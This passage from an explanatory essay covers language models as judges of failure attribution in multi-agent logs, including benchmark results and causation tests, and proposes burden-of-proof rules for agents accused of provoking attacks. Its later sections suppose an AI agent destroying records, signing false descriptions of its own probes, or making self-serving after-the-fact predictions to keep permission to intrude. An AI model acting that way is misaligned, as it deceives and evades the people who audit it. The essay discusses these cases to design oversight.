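Logs from AI agents can be long, so a reviewer may want a language model to read them and identify the cause. The usual test of this ability is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. The model must name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best scores in the original paper were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

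Later results are much better. The table gives accuracy on the benchmark's two parts, one with short logs from automatically generated systems and the other with longer logs from a hand-crafted system. Some rows show methods that trace how information or errors pass between steps, from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). The other rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, in which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models for the answer.

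| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-crafted system | Step, hand-crafted system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive influence graphs, with Claude Opus 5 | 71.20% | 55.20% | 63.79% | 29.31% |
| Error-propagation modelling, with GPT-4o (Liao and colleagues) | 66.67% | 50.00% | 74.14% | 32.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 65.08% | 52.38% | 67.86% | 35.71% |
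| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 61.90% | 46.03% | 78.57% | 39.29% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.67% | 50.79% | 82.14% | 35.71% |

The last three rows may not be comparable with the others, because their percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 and 28 logs, half the full number. Even so, the best methods choose the wrong step in almost half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

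Some of these errors may be disagreements with the annotators. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and settled the doubtful ones by discussion. Nobody reran the systems to check whether correcting the chosen step would have fixed the failure. Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 failures, avoids this problem because its builders started with successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept only those that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026).

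Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by whether its suggested correction works, so they don't need labels. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on some existing label-based tests. A judge that learned to do this would be useless for provoked attacks, where the last step before the damage is always the attack.

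None of these benchmarks includes a provoked attacker. The agents in Who&When are on the same side, and every log has exactly one correct culprit. A reviewer of a provoked attack also has to recognise cases where two acts jointly caused the attack, or where the agent's act wasn't a cause at all.

### Language models on causation problems

Other tests are closer to the questions a defence exception raises. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) includes 58 questions about whether someone's act was a necessary or a sufficient cause of an event. Researchers had devised many of the stories as counterexamples to definitions of actual causation. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It made 6 errors in 30 questions about necessary causes and 11 in 28 about sufficient ones, though it usually recalled the definitions correctly. That model is much older than those in the table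 above, so its score is a poor guide to current models.

The philosophical paper *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that chatbots often gave the answers people would give about preemption. In one case, A poisons a victim's coffee, so B, who was ready to do it, never does. A chatbot correctly named A's act as the cause. But this was not a large-scale test, and the chatbot could draw on many published discussions of that case. A model may do worse with unfamiliar material, such as a new server log.

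*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test, with 1,093 stories. Its annotations use the modified HP definition along with norms and intentions, and its correct answers come from experiments on people. In one story, a maintenance worker forgets to oil a machine, and a colleague from another department notices but leaves it dry. The answer marked correct is that the colleague's inaction also caused the breakdown. Guiding models through the theory step by step consistently brought their answers closer to people's. This is useful if we want a model to predict a human reviewer, but it is a drawback if the rule keeps causation separate from fault, because people's causal judgements mix the two.

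Models can also infer causes where there are none. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave three models data in which an outcome was equally common with and without a supposed cause. The models still tended to infer a causal link, though their estimates of its strength differed. A reviewer with the same bias would tend to find provocation in logs where a probe just happened to come before an attack. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) offers a way to check for such errors. It uses short stories with causal claims that a model must accept or reject, including claims that fail because of preemption.

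### Who has to prove it

When the attack rates are 60% and 50%, the accuser can't show that the probe was more likely than not necessary for the attack, and the agent can't show the opposite, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. A defence exception therefore needs a rule assigning that burden, and in many cases the rule will decide the outcome.

There is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on the agent, which knows what it did and why, usually keeps the records, and can keep good ones with little effort. If gaps in the records helped the agent, it would have a reason to create them. Du and Chen's auditing system handles gaps sensibly by reporting each party's responsibility as a range. Missing messages widen the range, so destroying evidence adds uncertainty but doesn't clear the agent. A signature shows who wrote an entry, but an agent can sign a false description of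 its own probe, so records from equipment it doesn't control are a useful check.

But if the agent always had the burden of proof, an attacker could disarm it just by accusing it, because the company can't search the operator's files to prove that she would have attacked anyway. A reasonable compromise would require the accuser to show first that the agent did something outside its declared baseline, and that the operator could have known about it before she attacked. The agent's side would then have to show that this act didn't cause the attack.

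The standard should also depend on the stakes. An agent that wrongly loses its permission to intrude can still use milder defences, but one that wrongly keeps it may break into somebody's machines on a pretext. Doubt should therefore count against the agent when deciding whether it may intrude, but in its owners' favour when deciding whether to punish them. Under Tian and Pearl's bounds, the agent would lose its permission if the upper bound were above one half, and its owners would face a penalty only if the lower bound were too. With rates of 60% and 50%, the agent would lose its permission and its owners would face no penalty.

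Using the upper bound in this way is harsh on the agent. If half of all operators attack when probed and half attack when not probed, the upper bound is 1, because the probe might provoke half of them and deter the other half. The agent's side should be allowed to lower the bound by showing that deterrence is rare among operators of this kind. It should have to produce evidence for this, because assuming that deterrence is rare always favours the agent.

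The agent may also supply the model of the attacker, for example by claiming that this operator had a 90% chance of attacking anyway. Such a claim is weak evidence if the agent makes it after the attack. A rule could require the agent to record its prediction before it acts, in a form it can't change later. Reviewers could then compare the predictions with what operators did when the agent skipped a probe at random. If operators it rated at 90% attack only 30% of the time when left alone, reviewers should stop accepting its predictions.
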